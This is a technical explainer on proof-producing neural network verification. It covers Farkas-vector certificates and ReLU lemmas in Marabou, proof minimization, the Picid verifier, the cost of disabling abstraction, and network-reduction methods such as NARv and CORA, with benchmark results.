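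2. Row 4 gives *f*₁ ≥ 1, with the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0).
3. Row 2 gives *b*₂ ≤ −2, with the vector −2 × (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) = (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0).

The split requires *b*₂ ≥ 0, a ground bound whose vector is zero. When a variable's lower and upper bounds conflict, subtracting the lower-bound vector from the upper-bound vector gives a Farkas vector for the leaf.

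The verifier thus stores 2*n* vectors of *m* numbers, which take O(*nm*) space however often it tightens a bound. A split adds new ground bounds and resets their vectors to zero, but the other vectors stay valid. Suppose a vector derives *p* ≤ 3 from *q* ≤ 4 and *s* ≥ 1 using the equation *p* = *q* − *s*. If a later split lowers the upper bound on *q* to 2, the same vector gives *p* ≤ 1, which is tighter than the original bound.

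### Lemmas for the ReLUs

A Farkas vector can justify only what follows from linear equations. If *f* = ReLU(*b*) and *f* is at most 5, then *b* is also at most 5, but no equation in the program implies this. Marabou records such a deduction as a *bound-tightening lemma*, which contains the new bound, a vector that proves the bound it was derived from, and the name of the rule used to derive it. The new bound then counts as a ground bound at that node of the tree and everywhere below it.

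The verifier and the checker must agree on the rules in advance. For ReLUs, Isac and colleagues supported five:

| Known bound | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| *f* ≥ *k*, with *k* positive | *b* ≥ *k* |
| *b* ≥ *k*, with *k* positive | *f* ≥ *k* |
| *f* ≤ *k* | *b* ≤ *k* |
| *b* ≤ *k*, with *k* zero or negative | *f* ≤ 0 |
| *b* ≤ *k*, with *k* positive | *f* ≤ *k* |

With these rules, the example needs no splits. Row 1 gives *b*₁ ≥ 1, and a lemma then gives *f*₁ ≥ 1. Row 2 now gives *b*₂ ≤ −2, and a second lemma gives *f*₂ ≤ 0. Row 3 requires *f*₂ − *y* = 0, which is impossible because *f*₂ − *y* is at most −0.25. The certificate is a single node with two lemmas and the vector (0, 0, 1), and it follows the same steps as the calculation by hand.

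On larger networks, lemmas reduce the number of splits in the same way. This matters because the size of the certificate depends heavily on that number (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025).

### What the checker does

The checker walks through the tree from the root and keeps a list of the current equations and bounds. It proceeds as follows:

1. It reads the query and confirms that the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints at the root match it.
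2. At each split, it confirms that the branches are the two phases of a ReLU in the query. A certificate that left out one half would fail here.
3. On entering a branch, it adds that branch's equations and bounds to its list.
4. For each lemma, it confirms that the deduction follows one of the permitted rules.
5. At each leaf, it multiplies the rows by the Farkas vector, adds them up, and confirms that the largest possible value of the sum is negative.

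The checker accepts the certificate if every step succeeds. It does not search, and its result does not depend on how the verifier chose its splits. It also never has to divide, which makes it less vulnerable to rounding errors than the verifier.

Rounding in the verifier can still invalidate a Farkas vector, and the checker then rejects the leaf even if it is contradictory. Isac and colleagues pass such leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver for formulas that mix logic and arithmetic. Solvers of this type usually calculate without rounding. They are far too slow for whole networks, but a leaf is a much smaller problem because the splits have already fixed many of its neurons. If the solver can produce its own proof, that proof could replace the faulty vector in the tree.

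### The 2022 results

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with four properties for each. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 of the 180 queries, and their certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per query on average.

The checker rejected 77 leaves, but cvc5 confirmed that all of them were contradictory, taking less than 20 seconds for each. All 113 answers were therefore right, even though some certificates were wrong. The rejected leaves came from 16 queries. Most of these queries had only a few, but one with apparent numerical problems had many more.

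Recording the certificates added 5.7% on average to Marabou's running time, compared with a version of Marabou that had some deduction methods switched off because they could not yet record proofs. Preprocessing stayed on, but it ran before proof production began, so no vector justified its steps. Checking was usually faster than solving. The paper reports the difference as "a factor of 66.5%", which could mean that checking took either one third or two thirds of the solving time.

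Marabou still produces proofs only when users turn that setting on, according to *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026). Proof production also does not work with split-and-conquer, the mode in which Marabou divides a query among parallel processes.

### Shrinking the certificates

Marabou originally stored every lemma as soon as it derived it, whether or not any leaf later used it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the resulting certificates for ACAS Xu contained 302,021 vectors on average, counting both leaves and lemmas. A network with 300 ReLUs leads to about 600 equations in Marabou's current encoding, so each vector can hold about 600 numbers and a certificate of that size up to 180 million. With 16 GB of memory, 57 of the 180 queries ran out of space.

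Their remedy uses the Farkas vector to identify the bounds behind each contradiction. If a variable has a positive coefficient in the combined row, the contradiction uses its upper bound, and if the coefficient is negative, it uses the lower bound. Whenever the verifier finishes a leaf, it looks up which of these bounds came from lemmas, then does the same for the vectors inside those lemmas, and so on back to the query and the splits. Each lemma may depend only on earlier ones, so this process cannot loop. Once the verifier has explored everything below a node, it deletes the unused lemmas at that node.

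A second technique removes lemmas that a leaf uses but could do without. In one of the paper's examples, the combined row is

*b*₃ − *f*₁ − 2*f*₂ − 4*f*₃ + 2*y* = 0

where the outputs *f* cannot be negative, *y* is at most −1, and a lemma has lowered the upper bound of *b*₃ from 1 to 0. The left-hand side is therefore at most −2. Without the lemma it could reach −1, but this is still negative, so the lemma is unnecessary. For each vector, the verifier sorts the lemmas by how much they contribute to the sum and drops the smallest contributions first, as long as the sum stays negative. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues prove that no other choice removes more lemmas from that vector's list. They also tried a variant that begins with the lemmas that themselves depend on many others, since removing one of these may make a whole chain redundant.

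The variant gave these averages on six benchmarks, over the queries that all versions of the tool solved:

| Benchmark | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking before (s) | Checking after (s) | Change in solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 | 8.2 | +8.4% |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 | 2.8 | +20.2% |
| Digit classifier | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633.5 | 365.3 | +10.0% |
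| Wine classifier | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 | 1.9 | −1.4% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +7.3% |
| Sentence classifiers | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 | 1.0 | +8.1% |

Certificates thus shrank by 37% to 82%, and checking time fell by about 30% to 88%. Solving took 7% to 20% longer on five of the benchmarks. It took slightly less time on the wine classifier, possibly because the new version also had more efficient data structures.

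The digit classifier is the only network in the table on which checking had taken longer than solving, at 1,633 seconds against 1,278. It is also the largest, with seven layers of 250 neurons. The set included all the competition benchmarks on which the proof-producing Marabou scaled reasonably well, so 1,750 neurons is a fair indication of the network size it could handle at the time.

Smaller certificates also let the verifier finish more queries. On ACAS Xu, tracing dependencies alone raised the number of UNSAT answers from 82 to 107. It also stopped queries from running out of memory, though 29 ran out of time. The two more aggressive versions produced smaller certificates but fewer UNSAT answers, 104 and 96.

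### Picid: learning from contradictions

Boolean satisfiability solvers owe much of their speed to *clause learning*. After each dead end, they identify the choices that caused it and rule out that combination from then on. Isac and colleagues suggested in 2022 that Farkas vectors could be used to do the same for neural networks. Picid, a verifier that joins Marabou to the Boolean solver CaDiCaL, implements this idea. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) explains that Picid uses the Farkas vector to isolate the splits responsible for a contradiction.

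Marabou's current encoding makes this easier. It gives every ReLU an auxiliary variable *a* = *f* − *b*, which can never be negative. To make a neuron active, the verifier now sets *b* ≥ 0 and *a* ≤ 0 instead of adding the equation *f* = *b*, so a split changes only bounds. At the example's leaf with both neurons active, the combined row becomes

−2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − *b*₂ − 2*a*₁ = 0

and the contradiction uses the lower bounds of *x*₁, *b*₂ and *a*₁ and the upper bound of *x*₂. Of these, only *b*₂ ≥ 0 comes from a split, because *a*₁ ≥ 0 holds for every input. The contradiction therefore has nothing to do with the first neuron being active. Picid can learn the clause "the second neuron is inactive", which is valid in the whole tree, although it found the contradiction two splits down. If the contradiction relies on lemmas, Picid traces them back to splits in the same way, using the minimization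 technique to keep the clause short. A short clause is valuable: one that forbids a single combination of two neurons' phases rules out a quarter of all activity patterns.

Picid also replaces Marabou's own certificate format with Alethe, a standard format for solvers of the same type as cvc5. An independent program called Carcara checks the result. Alethe needs every inequality spelled out, so Picid writes the bounds into the certificate with multipliers of their own. For the original version of the leaf, −2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − *b*₂ = 0, it would add

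2(*x*₁ − 2) ≥ 0, 2(1 − *x*₂) ≥ 0 and *b*₂ ≥ 0

All the variables cancel, and what remains is −2 ≥ 0.

Picid also changes the ReLU rules. It states each ReLU as a choice between an active phase, where *b* ≥ 0 and *a* ≤ 0, and an inactive phase, where *b* ≤ 0 and *f* ≤ 0, and derives each lemma by ordinary logic. For instance, if *b* is at least 1, the inactive phase is impossible, so the active phase holds and *a* is at most 0. The checker therefore needs no built-in knowledge of neural networks and no trusted list of ReLU rules. Picid supports the same deductions as Marabou's proof mode (linear bound tightening, ReLU lemmas and splits), along with the clauses. Its developers plan to add other piecewise-linear activation functions and incomplete verification methods.

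The evaluation compares Picid with a proof-producing Marabou on four benchmarks. Picid can also run in split-and-conquer mode, which the table lists as "parallel". The times are averages over the UNSAT queries that all three versions solved.

| Benchmark | Tool | UNSAT answers | Solving (s) | Checking (s) | Valid certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (180 queries) | Marabou | 84 | 646.6 | 566.0 | 83 |
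| | Picid | 98 | 255.7 | 172.9 | 97 |
| | Picid, parallel | 109 | 147.2 | 329.3 | 96 |
| Control systems (20) | Marabou | 8 | 252.8 | 271.8 | 5 |
| | Picid | 9 | 90.4 | 79.6 | 6 |
| | Picid, parallel | 10 | 55.8 | 200.1 | 7 |
| Sentence classifiers (1,080) | Marabou | 204 | 115.5 | 232.0 | 158 |
| | Picid | 249 | 19.1 | 50.2 | 203 |
| | Picid, parallel | 267 | 8.9 | 69.7 | 221 |
| Digit classifiers (540) | Marabou | 166 | 336.1 | 36.7 | 158 |
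| | Picid | 212 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 204 |
| | Picid, parallel | 200 | 51.7 | 23.9 | 192 |

Picid solved UNSAT queries between 2.5 and 6 times as fast as Marabou, so using the information in the certificates saved more time than producing it took. Checking the certificates took more than twice as long as solving on the sentence classifiers, and in parallel mode it took longer than solving on three of the four benchmarks. The parallel processes do not share learned information, and their separate proofs probably repeat much of the same work.

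Without parallel mode, Picid gave 568 UNSAT answers, and Carcara fully accepted the certificates for 510 of them. Checking another 54 exceeded the time or memory limit. Three certificates had gaps that Picid had marked after it detected numerical trouble, and Carcara rejected the remaining one.

One of the control-system queries shows why certificates are useful. Picid returned UNSAT, while Marabou returned SAT. Picid's result was wrong, but its certificate had gaps corresponding to the parts of the search it had solved incorrectly. A user could have used those gaps to find which parts to recheck, but would have had no warning from the result alone.

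Marabou now uses Picid's clause learning, and Davis and Wu have since sped up its search further. Before the search, their method fixes each unstable neuron as active, then as inactive, and records which other neurons each choice forces into one phase. The verifier uses these implications to discard branches early and to shorten learned clauses. With a limit of 20 minutes per query, the number of UNSAT answers rose from 99 to 124 on ACAS Xu and from 102 to 137 on digit classifiers.

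Davis and Wu measured speed and did not produce certificates for the new implications. Many of those implications come from a DeepPoly pass, whose bounds depend on the lines that enclose each ReLU. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues had left support for this kind of reasoning to future work. They described it as harder than what they had done so far, because the certificate would have to prove that the enclosing lines are valid.

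## Why abstraction is switched off when certificates are produced, and what that costs

Marabou uses abstraction heavily when it does not have to produce certificates. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes seven methods for bounding a whole network, from plain intervals to relaxations that an external optimisation program solves. By default, Marabou runs a DeepPoly pass at every new state of the search and uses the resulting bounds in the search, but it cannot do this when the user asks for certificates.

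### What the developers document

In 2022, Isac and colleagues ran their experiments with some of Marabou's bounding methods turned off, because they had not had time to add proof production to all of them. They planned to add further kinds of abstraction later, but the additions since then have mostly been of other kinds:

| Component | Without certificates | With certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex and case splits | Yes | Yes |
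| Interval tightening with single equations | Yes | Yes |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU and max pooling | Yes | Yes (Picid: ReLU only) |
| DeepPoly and other relaxations | Yes | No |
| Preprocessing | Yes | Runs, but without a proof |
| Parallel search | Yes | Only in Picid |
| Sigmoid and tanh | Yes | No |

Leaky ReLU lets a small fraction of a negative sum through, and max pooling outputs the largest of several values. Both consist of a few linear pieces, so the verifier can split on them as it does on a ReLU.

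Preprocessing is a form of abstraction that stays on when Marabou produces certificates. Before the search, Marabou propagates intervals through all the constraints, removes ReLUs whose phase is now fixed, merges variables that must be equal and deletes constants. The certificate covers only the resulting simplified query.

If preprocessing alone settles a query, there is no certificate. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) report in *Picid* that this happened to some of their test queries. On the sentence classifiers, 46 UNSAT answers had no checked certificate, and on the digit classifiers 8 had none. Both numbers were the same for Marabou, Picid and Picid in parallel mode, which would be unlikely if the checks had exceeded their time or memory limits. These 54 answers therefore most likely came from preprocessing.

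*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* gives two reasons why certificates limit the size of network a verifier can handle. Large certificates use up memory, and the verifier has to run without any optimisation that its proof format does not support. Duong, who develops certificates for other verifiers, lists compatibility as the first challenge, since verifiers differ in their algorithms and optimisations.

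A stricter checker narrows the choice further. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents Imarabou, a checker for Marabou's proof trees that its developers proved correct with the Imandra theorem prover. According to Picid's developers, Imarabou is limited to small networks because it doesn't support basic optimisations that verifiers use. They left the version of Marabou that works with Imarabou out of their comparison because it was too slow to be a competitive baseline.

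### Why relaxation lines are hard to certify

The 2022 restrictions were due to a lack of time, but relaxations are also harder to certify than intervals because of how the two methods work.

Marabou's checker accepts a contradiction if it can derive it by adding up the equations and bounds it already has. The upper line of a relaxation is not among these and does not follow from them. For example, if a neuron's sum *z* lies between −1 and 1, the linear constraints on its output *f* are *f* ≥ 0, *f* ≥ *z* and *f* ≤ 1. The values *z* = 0 and *f* = 1 satisfy all three but violate the upper line, *f* ≤ (*z* + 1)/2. A Farkas vector cannot prove the line because it can only combine constraints that these values satisfy.

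Proving that the line (*z* + 1)/2 is an upper bound on *f* takes two cases. If the neuron is inactive, *f* is 0, and (*z* + 1)/2 is at least 0 because *z* is at least −1. If the neuron is active, *f* equals *z*, and (*z* + 1)/2 is at least *z* because *z* is at most 1. A checker needs an additional rule for this argument, or it has to reject the bound even though it is correct.

The lower line causes no such trouble. For any slope *a* between 0 and 1,

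*f* − *az* = *a*(*f* − *z*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

and the right-hand side cannot be negative, because neither *f* − *z* nor *f* can. An ordinary Farkas vector covers this.

A new rule for upper lines would not be enough for Marabou, because each of its lemmas only gives a new limit for one variable, such as *f* ≤ 5. A relaxation line relates two variables, so Marabou would have to add it to the linear program as a row. Marabou now avoids adding rows once the search has begun, which cut the running time of its Simplex solver by more than half, according to Wu and colleagues. Because the number of rows stays fixed, the vectors in a certificate all have the same length.

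Each line is also reliable only if the range used to compute it is correct. Suppose a bug makes the verifier compute an upper limit of 0.5, instead of 1, for both sums in the network *y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), with inputs between 0 and 1. Each upper line becomes (*z* + 1)/3, and the verifier concludes that *y* is at most 2/3. But the inputs 1 and 0 give *y* = 1. Every step after the wrong limit is correct, so a checker that didn't verify the ranges would accept the false result.

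The certificate therefore has to justify the range of every neuron it relaxes. Those ranges may come from lines in earlier layers, which depend on ranges in still earlier layers, and so on back to the input. When a split narrows a neuron's range, the old line still holds, but the tighter line that the split allows is a new inequality and needs its own justification. With interval bounds, by contrast, the checker gets a tighter result by applying the old vector to the new limits.

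The size of the record is another obstacle. One DeepPoly pass produces a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, so a search with 1,000 states on a network with 300 ReLUs would produce 600,000 bounds. If each came with a vector of 600 numbers, the record would contain 360 million numbers and take up almost 3 GB.

Much of this record would probably be useless. In their work on proof minimization, Isac and colleagues examined certificates that contain only interval reasoning and ReLU lemmas. On ACAS Xu, 80% of the recorded vectors belonged to lemmas that no contradiction used. The share was 24% on the wine classifier and between 53% and 69% on the other four benchmarks. But tracing dependencies may save less with relaxations, because a bound from backward substitution can draw on the lines of nearly all the unstable neurons in earlier layers.

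Fast bounding code also discards the numbers needed for a certificate. During backward substitution, the program replaces each sum *z* by its definition. The coefficient of *z* just before this replacement is the Farkas vector's multiplier for the equation defining *z*. A program written for speed can overwrite that coefficient as soon as it moves on to the next layer, and keep only the finished limits. Saving every coefficient is possible but takes a lot of memory. For a network with seven layers of 250 neurons, computing the limits of all the hidden neurons produces about 2.6 million coefficients per search state, and a GPU verifier works on thousands of states at once.

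### Why a proof about a reduced network is not enough

Network reduction has a different problem. Marabou's checker first confirms that the certificate matches the query, so it rejects a certificate about a smaller network. The user could give the checker the smaller network as the query, but an accepted certificate would then prove nothing about the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* therefore adds a second proof, which shows that if the query on the smaller network is UNSAT, the original query is too.

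The reduction method in that work comes from CORA. It merges neurons with similar ranges and turns constants into intervals to cover the resulting error. A single input then produces a set of possible outputs, so the reduced network may not be a network in the usual sense. Marabou works with ordinary constants, so someone has to translate the reduced network into a standard query before Marabou can prove anything about it.

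### How much difference the lines can make

A constructed example shows how large the effect can be. The network adds the outputs of *n* separate copies of *y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), each with its own two inputs between 0 and 1. The forbidden outputs are all totals of *n* + 0.5 or more. Each copy outputs at most 1, so the total is at most *n* and the correct answer is UNSAT.

Suppose first that the verifier knows only *f* ≥ 0, *f* ≥ *z* and *f* ≤ 1 about each neuron it has not split. If the two inputs of a copy are equal, both sums are 0, but the constraints still allow both neurons to output 1. The copy can therefore contribute 2 to the total. A split on one of its neurons brings this down to 1:

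- If the neuron is inactive, it contributes 0, and the other neuron contributes at most 1.
- If the neuron is active, it contributes at most 1. The other neuron's sum cannot be positive, so a ReLU lemma sets its output to 0.

After splits in *k* of the copies, the constraints allow a total of

*k* + 2(*n* − *k*) = 2*n* − *k*

This is below *n* + 0.5 only if *k* = *n*. Every leaf of the proof tree is therefore at least *n* splits deep, so the tree has at least 2ⁿ leaves. For *n* = 20, the network has 40 hidden neurons, but the certificate needs at least 1,048,576 leaves. That is nearly three-quarters of the total in all 113 certificates from the 2022 experiments.

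Picid's clause learning would not help. Each contradiction depends on a split in every copy, so each learned clause has *n* conditions, and the verifier still needs 2ⁿ clauses to cover all the cases.

The verifier needs no splits when it uses the relaxation lines. The upper lines limit each copy to 1, as in the earlier single-copy calculation, so the total is at most *n*. The argument consists of 2*n* lines and one sum.

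This illustration doesn't show how often such cases occur. The lines give the exact maximum here, but on most networks they leave a gap and the verifier still has to split. A verifier that recognised the copies as independent could also bound each one separately, with two cases per copy. But the example does show that there is no fixed limit on how much larger a proof can get without the lines, because each additional copy doubles the number of leaves in that proof and adds only two lines to the proof that uses them.

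### What the published measurements cover

The 5.7% overhead in the 2022 experiments apparently comes only from recording, since the baseline also seems to have run without the unsupported components.

The full cost is the product of two factors. Let *A* be the running time of Marabou with all its features and no certificates, *B* the time with the unsupported features off, and *C* the time with those features off and recording on. Then

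*C*/*A* = (*C*/*B*) × (*B*/*A*)

The 2022 experiments measured *C*/*B* at about 1.057 but did not measure *B*/*A*, the slowdown from turning off the features. If Marabou took ten times as long without them, producing certificates would multiply the total running time by 10.57, and the published overhead would still be 5.7%. On easy queries *B*/*A* could be below 1, because DeepPoly passes also take time. In the example with *n* copies, *B*/*A* grows exponentially.

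Like the earlier evaluations, the tests of proof minimization and of Picid leave out Marabou with all its features enabled. They compare proof-producing verifiers with one another.

Some results do show how much individual features help. Picid restored parallel search and solved UNSAT queries between 1.1 and 2.1 times as fast with 16 cores as with one. Users who require certificates also can't currently use Davis and Wu's lookahead method, which relies partly on DeepPoly. They therefore lose about a fifth of the UNSAT answers that the method reached on ACAS Xu and a quarter of those on the digit classifiers. The results don't show how much of the method's gain is due to DeepPoly.

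Comparisons between whole tools also suggest that verification performs worse when it produces certificates, but they are less precise. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 139 ACAS Xu properties. Ladner and colleagues describe rules that cap the combined time limits for a benchmark at six hours, or less than three minutes per query on average. Picid had 90 minutes per query and proved 98 properties, or 109 in parallel mode. The two sets of queries were not the same, and α,β-CROWN used a GPU and a different algorithm, so certificates account for only part of the difference. In preliminary tests by Picid's developers, cvc5 solved no ACAS Xu query within two hours.

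Marabou came second overall in the 2023 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) and scored highest among the tools that ran without a GPU. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists Marabou as entering 11 benchmarks, using methods that include abstraction and parallel search. Two of those benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, consist of queries about photograph classifiers.

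In the 2025 tests of proof minimization, the proof-producing version scaled reasonably well on only four competition benchmarks. Of these, only ACAS Xu and the sentence classifiers were also among the 11. This comparison shows only where the developers thought each version was worth running, since a tool can enter a benchmark without solving much of it. Marabou was not among the 13 entrants in 2026, and no result from that year compares its full version with α,β-CROWN.

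Memory can run out even on small networks. The proof minimization tests included 12 queries about control systems, whose networks had 65 to 198 ReLUs. One UNSAT query ran out of memory in every version of the tool, although the limit in those tests was only 2 GB.

The competition does not reward anyone for accepting these costs, because a certificate earns no extra points.

### What each side guarantees

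The table compares α,β-CROWN, as the strongest example of a verifier built on bound propagation, with Marabou and Picid in proof-producing mode.

| | α,β-CROWN | Marabou and Picid with certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for an UNSAT answer | None beyond the answer | A certificate, unless preprocessing settles the query |
| What the user has to trust | The whole verifier, and Gurobi on some benchmarks | The checker, preprocessing and the code that reads the query |
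| Effect of a bug in the search | Possibly a false UNSAT answer that nobody notices | The checker rejects the certificate |
| Abstraction during the search | Relaxation lines with optimised slopes, cutting planes | Intervals and rules for activation functions |
| Activation functions | Many, including sigmoid and the products in transformers | ReLU, and in Marabou other piecewise-linear functions |
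| Largest networks in the tests | VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, partly on single-pixel queries | A digit classifier with 1,750 hidden neurons |
| Hardware | CPU or GPU | CPU |

Given unlimited time and exact arithmetic, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and Picid are all complete for ReLU networks. In practice, α,β-CROWN settles more queries, but Marabou and Picid give users better reason to believe the answer.

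*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* says that, as of 2025, proof-producing verifiers do not support abstraction-based reasoning. This is too broad, because interval propagation is itself an abstraction and Marabou has produced certificates for it since 2022. The claim is accurate for relaxation lines and reduced networks, provided the certificate has to include every step, as Marabou's does.

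Other certificates contain less detail. Duong and colleagues point out that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum and Marabou all alternate between splitting neurons and bounding the resulting parts, and they extended two verifiers to record only the splits. The verifier can then use any abstraction to finish a leaf, because the certificate does not record how it did so. The checker has to solve each leaf again with an optimisation program, so it does more work and the user has to trust that program. Because NeuralSAT can use any abstraction, Picid's developers expect it to be faster than their own tool but to produce much less detailed certificates. Technical problems kept them from running the comparison.

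## Verifying a smaller network and proving that the answer carries over

A verifier that can produce certificates only for small networks can still help verify a large one if a second proof shows that an UNSAT answer for the reduced network also holds for the original.

Take a network with one input *x* between 0.6 and 0.8 and three hidden neurons:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*/2 + 0.1)

*h*₃ = ReLU(*x*/2)

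The output is *y* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ − *h*₃. Interval propagation puts *h*₁ between 0.6 and 0.8, *h*₂ between 0.4 and 0.5, and *h*₃ between 0.3 and 0.4. The last two neurons hardly vary and have similar values, so a reduction method can remove both and put an interval in place of their contribution, −*h*₂ − *h*₃. That contribution is at least −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9 and at most −0.4 − 0.3 = −0.7. The reduced network is

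*y* = 2*h*₁ + *p*, where −0.9 ≤ *p* ≤ −0.7

and its output lies between 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 and 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9. If the forbidden outputs are 0 and below, the answer for the reduced network is UNSAT. The answer for the original is then UNSAT too, because for every *x* the original output is one of the outputs that the reduced network allows.

The reduction loses some precision. In the original network, *y* equals *x* − 0.1, so its true output range is only 0.5 to 0.7. Suppose the forbidden outputs are 0.35 and below. The reduced network then has a counterexample, *x* = 0.6 with *p* = −0.9, which gives 0.3. But the original network outputs 0.5 for *x* = 0.6, so the counterexample is *spurious*. The remedy is to *refine* the reduced network by restoring a neuron. With *h*₃ back, the network is *y* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₃ + *p*, with *p* between −0.5 and −0.4. Its lowest output is 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4,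 which is above 0.35, so the answer is UNSAT with one neuron still removed.

A verifier can repeat this until the reduced network yields UNSAT or a genuine counterexample. In the worst case, it restores every neuron of the original network. This general scheme is called *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* and, according to *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022), is common in model checking, the automatic analysis of hardware and software designs.

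### Early methods: merging by direction

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) applies the scheme to Marabou. It assumes a network with a single output *y* that must not exceed some constant. Adding a few neurons can put other properties into this form. If the reduced network outputs at least as much as the original for every input, then proving the bound for the reduced network also proves it for the original.

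Building such a network requires classifying each neuron by its effect on the output *y*. A neuron is *increasing* if raising its value raises *y*, and *decreasing* if lowering its value raises *y*. Many neurons have both effects, through different outgoing connections. The method therefore replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies that have the same incoming weights, and divides the outgoing connections among them by sign and by effect on the output. The new network computes the same function but can have four times as many hidden neurons.

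The method can now merge two neurons if they are in the same layer and have the same type. When two increasing neurons merge, the new neuron has the larger of their two weights on each incoming connection and the sum of their weights on each outgoing one. For example, ReLU(*x*₁ − 2*x*₂) and ReLU(4*x*₁ − *x*₂) merge into ReLU(4*x*₁ − *x*₂). As long as *x*₁ and *x*₂ are not negative, the new neuron's value is at least as large as either original's, so *y* cannot decrease. This is always true when *x*₁ and *x*₂ are outputs of an earlier ReLU layer. For decreasing neurons, the method uses the smaller of the two incoming weights.

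Repeated merging can leave as few as four neurons in a layer. In tests by Elboher and colleagues, merging as far as possible was almost always faster than stopping as soon as some sampled input violated the property on the reduced network, although they had expected stopping earlier to be better. When a counterexample is spurious, the method separates out a neuron whose value and incoming weights differ greatly from those of its merged group.

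Results on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks were mixed. On 90 queries about two properties, with a 20-hour limit, Marabou solved 58 with reduction and 35 without. On queries that both versions solved, reduction cut the median time from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. The reduced networks used to solve these queries averaged 385 neurons, more than the original's 310, because the copying step had first raised the number of hidden neurons from 300 to 1,200. On 900 robustness queries, reduction cut the median time from 15 seconds to 0.026, but Marabou solved fewer of them, 805 compared with 893 without reduction.

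Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, improved on this with a tool called NARv, whose copying step at most doubles the network's size. NARv can also *freeze* a neuron by replacing it with a constant, which is its upper limit if the neuron is increasing and its lower limit if it is decreasing. In one example, a network outputs 5 for a certain input. A merge raises that output to 15, while a freeze raises it only to 7.

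The experiments tested NARv on a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons and a photograph classifier with six layers of 100. Each query had a time limit of 10 hours. ε is the largest permitted change to a pixel.

| Network | ε | Queries | Solved by Marabou | Solved with NARv | Average time, Marabou (s) | Average time with NARv (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.02 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 60 | 100 |
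| Digits | 0.03 | 25 | 22 | 25 | 7,085 | 972 |
| Digits | 0.05 | 25 | 7 | 20 | 28,465 | 8,057 |
| Photographs | 0.001 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8,824 | 1,582 |
| Photographs | 0.004 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 36,000 | 15,201 |

Reduction slowed Marabou on the easiest queries but helped a great deal on the hard ones. On ACAS Xu robustness queries with ε = 0.04 and a one-hour limit, NARv solved 886 of 900, while the 2019 method solved 233 when it merged as far as possible and 327 when it stopped early. NARv's reduced networks still had 229 hidden neurons on average, down from 300.

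These results show how much reduction helped versions of Marabou from before its 2024 release. The gain for the current version may be quite different.

### CORA: merging by range

The running example uses a different method, which Ladner and Althoff (2023) developed for CORA in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*. It uses only each neuron's range, not its direction. Neurons in a layer form a *merge bucket* if all their ranges lie within a tolerance δ of a common value.

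Suppose the method removes the neurons of a bucket *B* from layer *k*, and neuron *i* has the range [*lᵢ*, *uᵢ*]. It then makes three changes:

- In layer *k*, it deletes the weights and constants that compute the neurons in *B*.
- In layer *k* + 1, it deletes the weights that multiply those neurons.
- To the sum that enters each neuron *j* of layer *k* + 1, it adds the interval

*Jⱼ* = Σ *wⱼᵢ*[*lᵢ*, *uᵢ*] (over all *i* in *B*)

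where *wⱼᵢ* is the deleted weight from neuron *i* to neuron *j*. In the running example, both deleted weights are −1, so the interval is −[0.4, 0.5] − [0.3, 0.4] = [−0.9, −0.7]. Although Ladner and Althoff speak of merging, nothing is left of the bucket except this interval.

The interval bounds the error in both directions, so the method doesn't need to copy neurons. It also works for any activation function that acts on one neuron at a time, such as the sigmoid. A freeze in NARv is similar, except that the safe end of the range is known, so NARv keeps only that end.

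CORA reduces the network while analysing it. It propagates a zonotope through the layers, and before each new layer it bounds that layer's neurons with plain intervals to find those with similar ranges. It removes these neurons and propagates the zonotope through the rest, so it never builds a zonotope for the full layer. CORA starts with a small share of neurons to keep and searches for the tolerance δ that produces this share. If it cannot prove the property, it refines the reduced network by raising the share, without using counterexamples.

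Ladner and Althoff tested the method mainly on sets of 100 correctly classified images. On digit classifiers with two to six layers of 256 neurons, only 5% to 15% of the neurons remained, and CORA still verified every image. On a sigmoid network with six layers of 200 neurons, 24% of the neurons remained with a tolerance of 0.1, and CORA verified 69% of the images that it could verify on the full network. With a tolerance of 0.005, 42% of the neurons remained, and CORA verified all of those images.

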